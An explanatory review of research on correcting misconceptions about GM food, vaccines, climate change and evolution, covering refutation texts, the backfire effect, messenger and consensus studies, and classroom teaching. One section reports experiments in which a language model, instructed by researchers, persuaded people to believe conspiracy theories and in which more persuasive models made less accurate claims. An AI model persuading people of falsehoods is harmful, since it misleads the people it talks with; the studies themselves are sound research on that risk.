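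Trevors and colleagues report that negative emotions significantly mediated the relation between purity and knowledge, meaning that purity was linked to knowledge by way of emotion. This can be true even if purity and knowledge show no overall relation. For example, if one extra point of concern for purity goes with half a point more frustration, and each point of frustration goes with a quiz score 0.2 points lower, the route through frustration lowers the score by 0.1 points. If people who care about food also read more attentively and gain 0.1 points that way, their scores end up no different from anyone else's.

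Students were randomly assigned a text, so differences between the two groups are good evidence that the refutation caused some of the bad feeling. It is less clear that identity made students susceptible to this effect. Researchers cannot randomly assign concern for purity, and students who had it may also have disliked GM food more or known more arguments against it. Students can also care about what they eat without belonging to any group, so this is only indirect evidence of identity-protective cognition. And although the students became more hostile to GM food than the comparison group, hostility is not a false belief, since a person can know exactly how GM food is made and still not want to eat it.

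Other experiments on GM food found less resistance. In *The Mediating Roles of Attitudes and Epistemic Beliefs in Knowledge Revision* (Vivian, 2018), 120 undergraduates also read either a refutation or an explanatory text, and those who read the refutation corrected significantly more misconceptions. In another study, 294 people read one of three refutations with different supporting information. About 20% scored lower on the study's knowledge measure afterwards, and 14% moved the wrong way in their attitudes. The people whose knowledge got worse reported more anger and confusion than those who corrected their mistakes. But everyone read a refutation, so the study can't show how many people would have done worse on a second test anyway, just from guessing.

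Vidigal and Jerit also studied GM food, and attribute some of the misinformation about it to people's tendency to protect their attitudes on topics they care deeply about. Since GM food has not been a partisan issue in the United States, strong attachment to a subject may be enough to produce some resistance, even without pressure from a political or religious group.

### Emotions during reading

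Trevors and colleagues asked about emotions once, after the students had finished. Jheng and colleagues wanted to know what people felt at each point in the text, so they had readers choose an emoji for every sentence. They recruited 56 adults online, with an average age of 40, to read stories about eight vaccine misconceptions. In one refutation, Brandon tells Nicole it doesn't matter that he hasn't been vaccinated, because he can rely on other people's vaccinations. Nicole says this isn't true and explains why relying on others is riskier. Some versions added positive or negative emotional content. The non-refutation version neither stated the misconception nor corrected it.

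People explained the facts about vaccines better after reading any kind of refutation than after the non-refutation version. Their answers to true-or-false questions did not differ, perhaps because many already knew or could guess the answers. Refutations also bored them less.

Readers who felt negative emotions at the sentence stating the correct conclusion gave poorer explanations afterwards than readers who felt positive ones. Jheng and colleagues suggest that such feelings may reflect a struggle to reconcile the new information with the old. But a reader who had not followed the text might also feel frustrated and explain it poorly, without resisting the correction.

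The negative refutations in the experiment made people more anxious and frustrated than the others did, yet people learned about as much from them. Negative feelings at the crucial sentence therefore seem more likely to be a symptom of some difficulty than its cause. With only 56 readers, though, the study could have missed a modest effect on learning. The analysis also left out participants' general hesitancy about vaccines, because they answered those questions only after reading, so it can't show whether the most committed sceptics were the ones who felt bad.

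Refutations that conflict with people's identity can also make them curious. Pekrun (2022), in *Emotions in Reading and Learning*, describes a study in which Trevors gave refutations to people likely to have strong views on immigration or vaccination. Those who felt more conflict with their identity reported more negative emotions, but also more surprise, curiosity and confusion. Gregoire's model allows for both reactions, since a person may treat an uncomfortable message as a challenge or as a threat.

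Moral conviction does not always make misconceptions harder to correct either. In *The moral side of the climate crisis*, Heddy, Lombardi and Danielson (2021) studied about 350 American university students training to be teachers. The students said whether they considered acting on climate change a moral imperative, opposed it on moral grounds or had no moral position, and gave three reasons. They then read a 1,000-word refutation of misconceptions about climate change. Before and after reading, they answered questions about what climate scientists think and rated two explanations of warming, one based on human activity and one on a stronger Sun.

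About 76% of the students called action a moral imperative and 22% had no moral position. Those who saw a moral imperative knew more about the scientific consensus from the start and found the human explanation the more plausible of the two, while those with no moral position found both equally plausible. Students whose moral conviction grew during the study also tended to learn more, though the correlation was only 0.20, so one change accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Students who felt more negative emotion also tended to accept the human explanation more.

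This is the reverse of the pattern for GM food, but the students had different things to be upset about. A student who cares about the climate may feel worse because she believes what she has read, while someone who prides herself on eating pure food may feel worse because the text contradicts her beliefs. A researcher therefore can't tell from a reader's anxiety alone whether she was resisting.

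Everyone in the study stated a moral position and read the refutation, so the study can't show that either caused the learning. Students morally opposed to climate action matter most here, but they made up only 2% of the sample, too few to analyse. For nearly everyone else, the refutation was agreeable or at least unthreatening.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

A correction does harm if it strengthens the misconception it was meant to fix. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) traces this worry to *When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, and some students' articles also included a correction.

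In the best-known experiment, an article quoted President George W. Bush on the danger that Iraq would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described an official American report that found Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely than those who did not to agree that Iraq had had such weapons. In a second experiment with a simpler question, this correction did not backfire among conservatives as a whole, but a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue did backfire.

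Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the "Backfire Effect"*, their early results covered 8,100 people and 36 political topics, and only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired. By the time they published *The Elusive Backfire Effect* in 2019, they had tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people. When they asked about Iraq in simpler words, the backfire disappeared.

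The wording of the original question may partly explain the result. The question was whether Iraq had had weapons but had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. A conservative who had just read that inspectors found nothing might agree, because hiding the weapons would explain why none were found. He would have accepted the fact in the correction but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

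Backfire remains possible, as Cook and Lewandowsky's results among American supporters of unregulated markets show, but it is rare. Danielson and colleagues found no sign of widespread backfire in refutations of scientific misconceptions, and Guess and Coppock found none when people read studies that contradicted their views on the death penalty.

Nyhan reassessed the idea in *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021). He concluded that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that their effects fade and that politicians and the media keep supplying people with false claims that suit their side. If he is right, a survey taken a year after a correction could find the same beliefs whether or not the correction worked at first.

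### Beliefs move more than attitudes

Researchers now broadly agree that corrections make factual beliefs more accurate on both sides of politics, though often not by much. Full Fact's *Our "backfire effect" research review* describes a study in which both Democrats and Republicans changed their beliefs substantially after reading corrections of statements Donald Trump made before the 2016 presidential election. Attitudes towards a politician or a policy usually change less. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected Trump's claims about crime and unemployment. His supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs but liked him as much as before.

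There is less evidence on scientific topics. Danielson and colleagues found only seven studies that measured attitudes. The average effect was 0.08, but the true figure could plausibly be between −0.12 and 0.28, so these studies may have failed to detect a small effect of refutations on attitudes.

When a refutation changes people's beliefs more than their attitudes, they are not necessarily protecting anything. Suppose a voter's support for a carbon tax depends equally on five considerations, including how likely she thinks it is that humans are warming the planet. If a refutation raises that likelihood by 20 percentage points, her support should rise by only 4 points on a scale of 100, even if she reasons perfectly. Attitudes can also change when a message addresses other considerations, which for this voter might include the price of petrol. In one experiment, 424 students in three countries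 read a refutation about GM food and then learned about its advantages, its disadvantages or both. Those who read only about advantages ended up with more favourable attitudes than those who read only about disadvantages.

Ruth, though, finds it harder to separate belief from attitude, because her community objects to the factual claim that humans evolved. She can't concede the fact and keep the group's position, the way Trump's supporters could.

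### How long corrections last

Some refutations start to lose their effect within days. Jheng and colleagues cite one study in which people's belief in misinformation was back at its original level a week after a refutation, and another in which false beliefs began to return after two days. Danielson and colleagues describe a refutation of myths about autism whose effect faded even among people who knew the subject well.

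Other gains last much longer. In one comparison, refutations had still reduced misconceptions more than ordinary texts two weeks later. Danielson and colleagues mention an advantage that remained six months after teaching, and in their meta-analysis the length of the delay did not predict the size of the effect. That doesn't show that the effect never fades, since the studies with long delays may also have used better texts or more teaching. A fair test of whether it fades would measure the same people several times.

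Nyhan, Porter and Wood studied how science coverage affects beliefs about climate change, and whether the effects last, in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage on climate beliefs and attitudes* (2022). They surveyed almost 3,000 Americans repeatedly and randomly assigned what they read between surveys. Articles about climate science immediately made both Republicans' and Democrats' beliefs more accurate, and made people more likely to want the government to act. These gains soon shrank. Some participants later read opinion articles sceptical of climate change, which reduced the gains further and in some cases wiped them out.

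The articles were ordinary journalism, and the effect of a refutation that named the sceptics' arguments in advance might have lasted longer. Still, the experiment shows how a misconception can survive in people who respond well to evidence. A Republican may believe an accurate article, partly forget it within days and then hear the opposite on the radio.

When people return to a misconception after a correction, it is hard to tell whether they forgot the correction or rejected it out of loyalty to their group. KReC predicts that a misconception will return when people forget the correct explanation, whatever group they belong to. Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, found that people often went back to a false claim because they no longer remembered that it was false. A reminder should help them more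 than it would help someone who remembers the correction but stopped accepting it after talking to her friends. Follow-up surveys therefore need to ask what people remember of the correction as well as what they believe.

### Refutation by AI in conversation

Someone writing a printed refutation has to guess what readers believe and why. If Ruth rejects evolution because of gaps in the fossil record, a page about finches won't address her objection. An AI system can ask for her reasons first and respond to those.

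Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested refutations of conspiracy theories in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group talked to the system about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. About a quarter of the believers no longer thought their theory more likely true than false. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the system's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

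The effect also appeared among people who said the theory was important to how they saw themselves. That is encouraging, but such a person may not lose any friends by changing her mind about the Moon landings. The conversations were also private, so nobody had to defend her answers to her family. Because the comparison group discussed something else, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from tailoring. A long printed refutation with the same facts might have achieved some of it.

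The results for climate change look more modest. In *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, Hornsey and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot made sceptics somewhat less sceptical, but some of the gain faded afterwards. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) also reduced doubts by having an AI system respond to each person's reasons for doubt. Climate sceptics who have heard many arguments from their own side may be harder to persuade than someone whose theory rests on two or three supposed facts that nobody has challenged. They will also keep hearing those arguments after the conversation.

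AI systems can use the same skill to mislead. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had about 2,700 Americans talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. Without its usual safeguards, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The standard version produced similar results. Participants rated the model more favourably when it argued for the theory.

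The experiment shows that being persuaded by a fluent, well-informed system is poor evidence that the system is right. It doesn't show that AI could talk a committed biologist out of evolution, because these participants started out undecided. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found a related problem. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

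Costello and colleagues found two partial remedies for conspiracy theories promoted by GPT-4o. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote them, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the false beliefs created by the first. The instruction depends on whoever controls the model wanting it to be accurate, and the correction needs someone to notice the falsehood and answer it. In AI debate, the opposing debater is supposed to do this before the judge decides.

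## Experiments that change the messenger or lower the threat

Researchers can keep the facts in a correction the same and change either who presents them or what a reader would have to give up by agreeing. A trusted speaker should help Ruth if her main obstacle is distrust of biologists, but may help less if she fears losing her faith or her friends.

### How surveys measure trust in scientists

Ruth may think a biologist knows a great deal about fossils and reports them honestly, but suspect that he wants to turn young people against the church. Telling her about his degrees won't help, because she doesn't doubt his competence. The Bayesian example represented his reliability with a single number, which doesn't distinguish between these judgments.

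In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) asked 71,922 people 12 questions to measure separately how they rated scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill and openness to other people's views. Scores ran from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| Quality | Average score | One of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% think scientists are qualified to do high-impact research |
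| Honesty | 3.58 | 57% think most scientists are honest |
| Goodwill | 3.55 | 56% think most scientists care about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% think scientists pay attention to others' views |

People are more confident that scientists know their subject than that they mean well. Still, only 11% thought most scientists were dishonest, and 15% thought most were unconcerned about people's well-being. Most of the others chose the middle of the scale. The average rating across all four qualities was 3.62, and no country had low trust overall.

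Religious people trusted scientists very slightly more than other people did, though the link varied between countries. It was positive in Muslim countries such as Türkiye and Bangladesh, while earlier research in the United States had linked religion with negative attitudes to science. American liberals trusted scientists more than American conservatives did, but Cologna and colleagues found no clear link between trust and being liberal or conservative in 48 countries. In parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. Cologna and colleagues suggest that what party leaders say about scientists may matter more than ideology. Consistent with this, climate scepticism goes with conservatism in the United States but not in most other countries.

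These figures are weak evidence of trust on a disputed topic, because the survey described scientists as people who study nature, medicine, physics, economics, history and psychology, among other things. Ruth could give scientists a high score while thinking of the doctors who treated her mother. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises research on trust for assuming that people see all scientific occupations alike.

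### Corrections from politicians of either party

Surveys can't show whether trust in a speaker changes what people believe, because people may also come to trust speakers they already agree with. The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs varied the speaker in an experiment they describe in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). They recruited 1,338 Americans online, who all read an article in which a Republican senator, James Inhofe, called environmental regulation "alarmist" and climate science unsettled. All but one group then read a correction with the same findings and closing quotation, attributed to scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians depending on the group.

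Corrections from Republicans were the most likely to persuade Republican and independent readers. The advantage was largest on the question of how serious a problem climate change is, where a correction from Republicans had up to 15% more influence than one from scientists. Democrats also agreed with climate science more after reading a correction from Republicans than after one from their own party. On average, corrections from scientists had a moderate effect and those from Democrats had a slight one.

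A Republican reader might be persuaded because someone on her own side has made it safe to agree. She might also find a Republican who contradicts his party more credible, because he has something to lose and so probably means what he says. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman, lost his seat in a 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change. Only credibility explains why Democrats also found Republicans more persuasive than fellow Democrats, but Republican readers may have had both reasons.

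An earlier pilot by Benegal and Scruggs, with about 970 people, gives a rough idea of the effect sizes. The table shows how much each correction changed agreement that human activity affects the climate, on a ten-point scale, compared with reading the misinformation alone.

| Readers | Correction from scientists | From Democrats | From Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.79 |
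| Independents | +1.10 | +0.51 | +1.23 |
| Democrats | +0.02 | −0.44 | −0.40 |

Among Republican readers, Republican politicians did 0.65 points better than scientists. But only 64 Republicans read one version and 46 the other, so the margin of error is about 1.1 points and the difference could be due to chance. The pilot also used real quotations, which differed between speakers. The main experiment fixed that problem, but only about a fifth of its participants were Republicans, or roughly 70 per version.

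A later test was less encouraging. Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* that adding a party's endorsement or a statement about scientific consensus to a correction made little difference. The right messenger may help with some corrections, but it would be unwise to count on it.

### Telling people that scientists agree

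Correcting people who underestimate the scientific consensus on climate change doesn't require a different speaker. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 10,527 people and told some of them that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Beforehand, 72% of participants underestimated the figure, and the average estimate was 12 percentage points too low.

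Compared with a control message, the 97% figure had the following effects, measured in standard deviations as in the studies of refutation:

- estimate of the scientific consensus: 0.47
- belief that human activity is the main cause: 0.10
- belief that climate change is happening: 0.06
- worry about climate change: 0.05
- support for public action: 0.02

The average person who read the message gave a higher estimate of the consensus than about 68% of the control group, but was more convinced that humans cause climate change than only about 54%. The effect on support for action was too small to distinguish from zero. A second version, which added that 88% of the experts surveyed considered climate change a crisis, was no more effective.

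People can accept that climate scientists agree without accepting their conclusions. Someone who thinks the scientists agree because their careers depend on it learns from a message about the consensus only that the pressure to conform is strong. Such distrust could limit the message's effect on belief, but a small effect doesn't prove distrust. A person who already thinks 85% of scientists agree has little reason to change her mind when she learns that the figure is 97%.

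People on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists changed their estimates of the consensus at least as much as others did, apparently because they started with lower estimates. This counts against the idea that such people dismiss any unwelcome fact about climate science. But Većkalov and colleagues compared the groups only on these estimates, so the comparisons don't show whether distrustful people were equally willing to change their minds about the climate.

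Kahan's findings suggested that consensus messages would contain nothing new for many Republicans. But in a March 2018 Gallup poll cited by The Monkey Cage, only 42% of Republicans agreed that there was a scientific consensus. Some of the rest may have been expressing their own doubts, but others probably didn't know about the consensus, so the message would be new to them, though it might not change much.

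It is also hard to tell how much the consensus itself contributes. When readers see that 97% of climate scientists blame human activity for climate change, they learn both the cause and how many scientists agree on it. Chockalingam and colleagues criticise climate studies for often failing to isolate the effect of consensus. A fair test would give the comparison group the same explanation without the percentage. Another approach is to vary the percentage, as in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, where some people read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others read that 63% did. Beliefs shifted with people's estimates of the consensus.

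Other claims people hear can weaken the message. In one American experiment, claims that politics had influenced the science undermined a consensus statement among nearly all Democrats and Republicans. Such claims give supporters of either party a reason to trust the science less. Party identity also limited the statement's effect among well-informed Republicans, but the researchers considered politicisation the bigger obstacle.

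### When people dislike the solution

Some people may object less to a scientific finding than to what they expect governments to do about it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea in four studies. In one experiment, people read about climate change and a proposed policy for addressing it, either regulation or a plan for the country to profit from green technology. They then said whether they agreed with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

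According to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), 17% of Republicans agreed with the IPCC when the proposed policy was regulation and 64% agreed when it was green technology, while about 80% of Democrats agreed in both cases. In another study, on crime, supporters of gun control also became sceptical about a problem when they disliked its solution. Campbell summed up the idea in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), saying that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

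Campbell pointed out that, logically, a proposed solution shouldn't affect whether someone believes in the problem. This is true if the reader has checked the evidence herself. But a reader who relies on an expert panel has some reason to suspect exaggeration if its findings always seem to support policies its members already wanted. That suspicion is less plausible when the proposed policy would please business. The Republicans in the experiment could therefore have been protecting their values or judging whether the panel was acting in good faith. To separate these explanations, researchers could attribute the finding to scientists and the policy to a politician the scientists had never met. If the policy still affected belief, distrust of the scientists would be a less likely explanation.

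People might resist evolution because they think it implies there is no God, much as they resist other findings that seem to imply an unwelcome policy. Pew found that many religious Americans say humans evolved when the same answer lets them credit God. If Ruth thinks that accepting evolution means giving up her faith, learning that many believers accept both might persuade her more than another fossil would. But Pew added an option to a survey question and didn't test persuasion, and Ruth's church might also reject the idea that God guided evolution.

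The gap between 17% and 64% is very large for a few lines of text. The researchers said that studies with larger samples would give a clearer picture. A large direct replication would have to find a similar gap before anyone could treat 47 points as the typical effect.

### Self-affirmation

Researchers have also tried to make people feel less threatened by the facts. In self-affirmation experiments, participants reflect on a value or personal quality that matters to them but is unrelated to the topic, such as kindness, before they see unwelcome information. The theory is that people who feel secure about themselves have less need to defend any one belief.

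Self-affirmation showed promise in early experiments on political facts. One asked supporters of withdrawing American troops from Iraq whether a temporary increase in troops had worked, a question they might prefer not to answer accurately. Self-affirmation substantially reduced false or unsupported answers among people in this kind of position. It had between a third and two-thirds of the effect of showing them the facts in a graph, although it gave them no new information.

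Later work didn't support this. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, Lyons, Farhart and colleagues bring together studies by several teams, which used different exercises and consistently found little effect on policy attitudes, factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs or hostility towards the other party. The researchers included Nyhan and Reifler, whose 2010 paper had started the worry about backfire. Because the studies differed, one badly designed exercise can't explain all the disappointing results.

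These experiments still don't show that threat is unimportant. Writing about kindness may not make a strong partisan feel any safer when she reads that her party is wrong. It also doesn't change the social consequences of agreeing. Ruth could feel good about herself and still expect her friends to disapprove on Sunday. Self-affirmation experiments test whether people resist facts to protect their self-respect, not whether they do so to keep their place in a group.

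### Comparing the effects on one scale

Separate experiments use different questions and samples, so their results are hard to compare. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 approaches at once on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one approach or to a control group that read a literary passage, then measured belief in climate change and support for climate policy on scales from 0 to 100.

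Making climate change feel closer to home raised average belief the most, by 2.3 points. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Gloomy messages increased the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points. But none of the approaches increased the number of trees people earned by doing a tedious task, and several reduced it, perhaps because they had already taken up people's time. Average belief was about 86 out of 100 without any persuasion, so many people's scores could not rise much.

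The effects were weaker among sceptics, defined as people whose initial belief was below 35. Some approaches, including the one that made climate change feel closer, still increased their belief, but most did little to increase their support for policy. Gloomy messages reduced policy support among people with low or moderate belief. The results for sceptics are less certain than the averages because the researchers estimated people's initial beliefs statistically instead of asking about them beforehand.

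Some countries' results also differed oddly from the overall averages. Telling people about the scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. With so many approaches and countries, some such differences will arise by chance, so this result alone isn't enough reason for a campaign in Canada to abandon the message.

One of the 11 approaches changed how people saw their group by correcting mistaken ideas about what other people think. It had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share information. A more focused experiment told Republicans how many other Republicans, or how many Americans, accept that climate change is happening. Republicans tend to underestimate both numbers. The information changed their view of where their party stands, but changing what people do about the climate seems to take more. If Republicans doubted climate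 change mainly because they thought their party required them to, learning that many fellow Republicans accept it should have made more difference.

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed more than one attitude, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. Each message worked about equally well on both parties, including those written to appeal to one of them. In five smaller studies, the same researchers had tried to replicate three highly cited strategies and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone.

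According to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, the message that worked best described the scientific consensus and warned readers about fake debates meant to undermine it. Such a warning gives people a reason to discount sceptics they hear later. An appeal to protect the purity of American land also did well compared with the other messages in the study. Another preregistered experiment tested three environmental messages based on values that conservatives tend to emphasise, such as loyalty to one's group, and none narrowed the political divide.

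A meta-analysis of 76 American experiments with about 76,000 participants had already found that attempts to change attitudes about climate change shifted them by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, with no reliable difference between political groups. The 47-point change among Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment looks exceptional next to results like these. Campbell and Kay asked people who had read about a particular policy whether they agreed with the IPCC, and the answers may have been unusually sensitive to the policy.

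### How far trust and loyalty limit refutation

In the large American studies, messages about climate change move Republicans about as far as Democrats, which is not very far, though Republicans start from a more sceptical position. If loyalty made Republicans reject whatever conflicts with their party's position, the messages should work much better on Democrats. Loyalty and distrust seem to influence what people believe before an experiment more than how they respond during it, and reading one page won't completely undo the effect of listening to sceptical politicians and broadcasters for twenty years.

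Committed sceptics can respond to evidence too. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment with 935 American climate sceptics, most of whom read one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change. They saw climate change as 0.23 standard deviations more urgent than sceptics who read an unrelated article did. The effect across beliefs, policy support, personal action and donations combined was only 0.07 standard deviations. As with corrections of politicians' claims, people's beliefs changed more than their willingness to act on them.

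People might also deny climate change to save money. Researchers ran an experiment in which participants decided how much to donate to fight climate change, so playing down the problem would have given them an excuse to keep their money. The researchers tried five treatments and found no strong sign of motivated reasoning. A few dollars are a weak incentive compared with a lifelong friendship, but the result is a reason not to assume that people distort their beliefs whenever they have a motive to.

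Researchers know less about how to increase trust. *Preregistration*, a plan for testing 20 messages meant to raise Americans' trust in climate scientists, describes a mixed record. People credited scientists with more expertise when the scientists presented both sides of an argument, and found them more trustworthy after reading short biographies of them. But messages tailored to American conservatives didn't change their trust in scientists. Most of this work concerned scientists in general, and people see climate scientists differently. Researchers would also have to show separately that people who come to trust a scientist more will then believe an unwelcome claim from that scientist.

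The biggest gap in these experiments is what people lose by accepting a correction. Participants mostly answered alone and online, and could change their minds without anyone they knew finding out. Changing who delivers a correction doesn't show Ruth whether her friends will still want her company if she accepts it. Nearly all of the experiments were also about climate change, where the relevant group is usually a political party. A church can matter more in daily life, and its members may notice when someone changes her mind. The closest test for evolution comes from biology classes in which students meet religious scientists who accept it.

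## Classroom studies of evolution and climate teaching

A school or university course can last for weeks, which gives students time to raise objections, hear what their classmates think and go home to families who may disagree. Studies of these courses can show whether a student's change of mind lasts when people around them might object to it, which most experiments with single messages cannot.

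However, teachers decide whether to let researchers in, so the classes in these studies may be unusual. It is also hard to say which lesson in a course persuaded students who come to accept evolution. Students may also give the answers they think their teacher wants, which is less of a concern in anonymous online surveys of adults.

### The belief that evolution requires atheism

Many biology students think that nobody can both accept evolution and believe in God. Barnes, Dunlop and colleagues (2020), in *"Accepting Evolution Means You Can't Believe in God"*, asked 1,081 students at one American university which religious ideas a person would have to reject to accept evolution. About half wrote that the person would have to give up God or religion. The question was somewhat leading, because it implied that the person would have to reject something. In a second survey, 1,898 students in eight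 states could choose an answer that left God's existence open, but 56.5% still described evolution as atheistic.

In the first survey, religious students were no more likely than others to say that evolution is atheistic. The idea therefore looks more like an ordinary misconception than an excuse for rejecting evolution, since an excuse should have been more common among students who wanted one. But it seems to matter more to religious students. Among the most religious students in the second survey, those who thought evolution was atheistic accepted it less and felt less comfortable learning about it than those who thought it left God's existence open. The survey can't show which came first, since a student who already rejects evolution may then call it atheistic.

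Barnes, Supriya and colleagues (2021), in *A New Measure of Students' Perceived Conflict between Evolution and Religion*, asked students in 26 biology courses how much evolution conflicted with their belief in God, their other religious beliefs, their religion's teachings and the beliefs of their religious community. The answers predicted acceptance of evolution better than students' religiosity, denomination or understanding of evolution did. Adding perceived conflict to a statistical model that already contained those measures more than doubled its ability to predict acceptance. This may be partly because perceived conflict and acceptance overlap, since a student who rejects evolution on religious grounds will naturally report a conflict. Still, perceived conflict helps explain why some devout students accept evolution and others don't.

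A teacher may be able to change Ruth's view of what her faith requires, but not what her pastor and friends think. Ruth may also have worries that have little to do with God's existence. *Changing Minds?* (2008), a review of obstacles to learning about evolution, describes a survey that asked undergraduates how believing in evolution affects people. Both those who accepted evolution and those who rejected it thought that believing in it would make people more selfish and racist and weaken their sense of purpose.

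### Teaching that lowers perceived conflict

A teacher can start by explaining the limits of what science claims. Biologists have strong evidence that humans share ancestors with other apes, but they have no test of whether God intended it. In *Muslim undergraduate biology students' evolution acceptance in the United States*, Barnes, Roberts and colleagues (2021) recommend describing evolution as agnostic. The biologist Thomas Huxley, who coined the word, thought people should not claim to know things without scientific grounds, and he applied this to most arguments both for and against religion.

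Teachers can also introduce religious scientists who accept evolution, such as Francis Collins, the Christian geneticist who led the Human Genome Project. His example shows devout students that someone like them has accepted evolution and kept his faith. Or they can describe the range of views people hold. A student who has heard only of atheists and creationists may not know that nearly half of Americans told Pew that God guided or allowed human evolution.

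In *Reconciling evolution*, Tolman, Ferguson and colleagues (2020) tried this kind of teaching in both a theology course and a biology course. They contrast it with assuming that students who reject evolution simply lack knowledge.

Barnes and Brownell (2018), in *Experiences and practices of evolution instructors at Christian universities*, report earlier interviews with 32 instructors at American public universities and community colleges, most of whom were not trying to reduce conflict between religion and evolution. Only 32% of biologists believe in God, compared with 83% of the American public, so many instructors may not realise how much this conflict matters to their students. Some may keep quiet about religion to avoid causing conflict, but their students often arrive believing that it exists. *The impact of religious cultural competence on student acceptance* reports that students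 who thought their instructor was negative about religion felt less comfortable and accepted evolution less.

### Tests of this teaching

The best evidence that these methods work comes from a randomised experiment by Aini, Edwards and colleagues (2025), who assigned 2,623 students in 19 American biology courses to watch one of three videos about evolution. Two of the videos tried to reduce conflict with religion, one with a Christian instructor and one with a non-religious instructor, and the third didn't. Students who watched either of the first two came to see less conflict and accepted human evolution more than students who watched the third. For most students, it made little difference whether the instructor was Christian or non-religious. This suggests that many religious students are willing to hear from a non-believer that they needn't give up their faith, so distrust of irreligious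 biologists is probably not their main obstacle to accepting evolution. But each student watched only one video, so the results may not apply to a whole course.

Most studies of longer lessons have had weaker designs. Jensen, Bourne and colleagues (2025), in *Offering Alternatives to Biblical Literalism May Be the Key*, studied 186 biology students at a private university where almost everyone belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Before the unit on evolution, the students had a one-day lesson on how it could be compatible with their faith. According to PsyPost's *Reframing biblical interpretation helps religious students accept evolution*, their acceptance of evolution rose and they remained as religious as before. But a rise between two surveys doesn't show that the lesson caused it.

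Ferguson and Jensen (2021), in *Role models, compatibility, and knowledge lead to increased evolution acceptance*, studied 327 students at several other religious institutions and found significant gains in acceptance at some but not all of them. At one evangelical university, students had a religious scientist as their instructor and read Collins's *The Language of God*. Of those who had seen a conflict between evolution and their beliefs, 31% moved closer to the scientific view. Many evangelical students are strongly committed to reading the Bible literally, and for them the conflict is real. A student who believes that God made Adam from dust a few thousand years ago can't reconcile this with human evolution just by learning that a scientist is religious.

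An early version of this teaching took two weeks. Scientific American reported in 2017 that the number of students who saw a conflict between religion and evolution had halved in a class of 60, and that a six-minute version also looked promising. If six minutes works about as well as two weeks, perhaps many students only needed to hear that religious people accept evolution. Or students may quickly work out which answer their lecturer would like.

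In *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education*, Aini, Supriya and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,719 students in 55 introductory biology courses across 14 states before and after their usual evolution lessons. In the second survey, students also reported whether their instructor had helped them realise that some religious leaders and scientists accept evolution, and whether the instructor had let them make up their own minds.

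Highly religious Christians who noticed more religious role models accepted human evolution more by the end, after allowing for their initial views and understanding. There was no clear link for other students. Students who felt freer to decide also accepted evolution more, whether or not they were religious. Both links were weak. For each extra unit on the researchers' agreement scale, acceptance was 0.04 points higher for role models among highly religious Christians and 0.08 points higher for freedom to decide.

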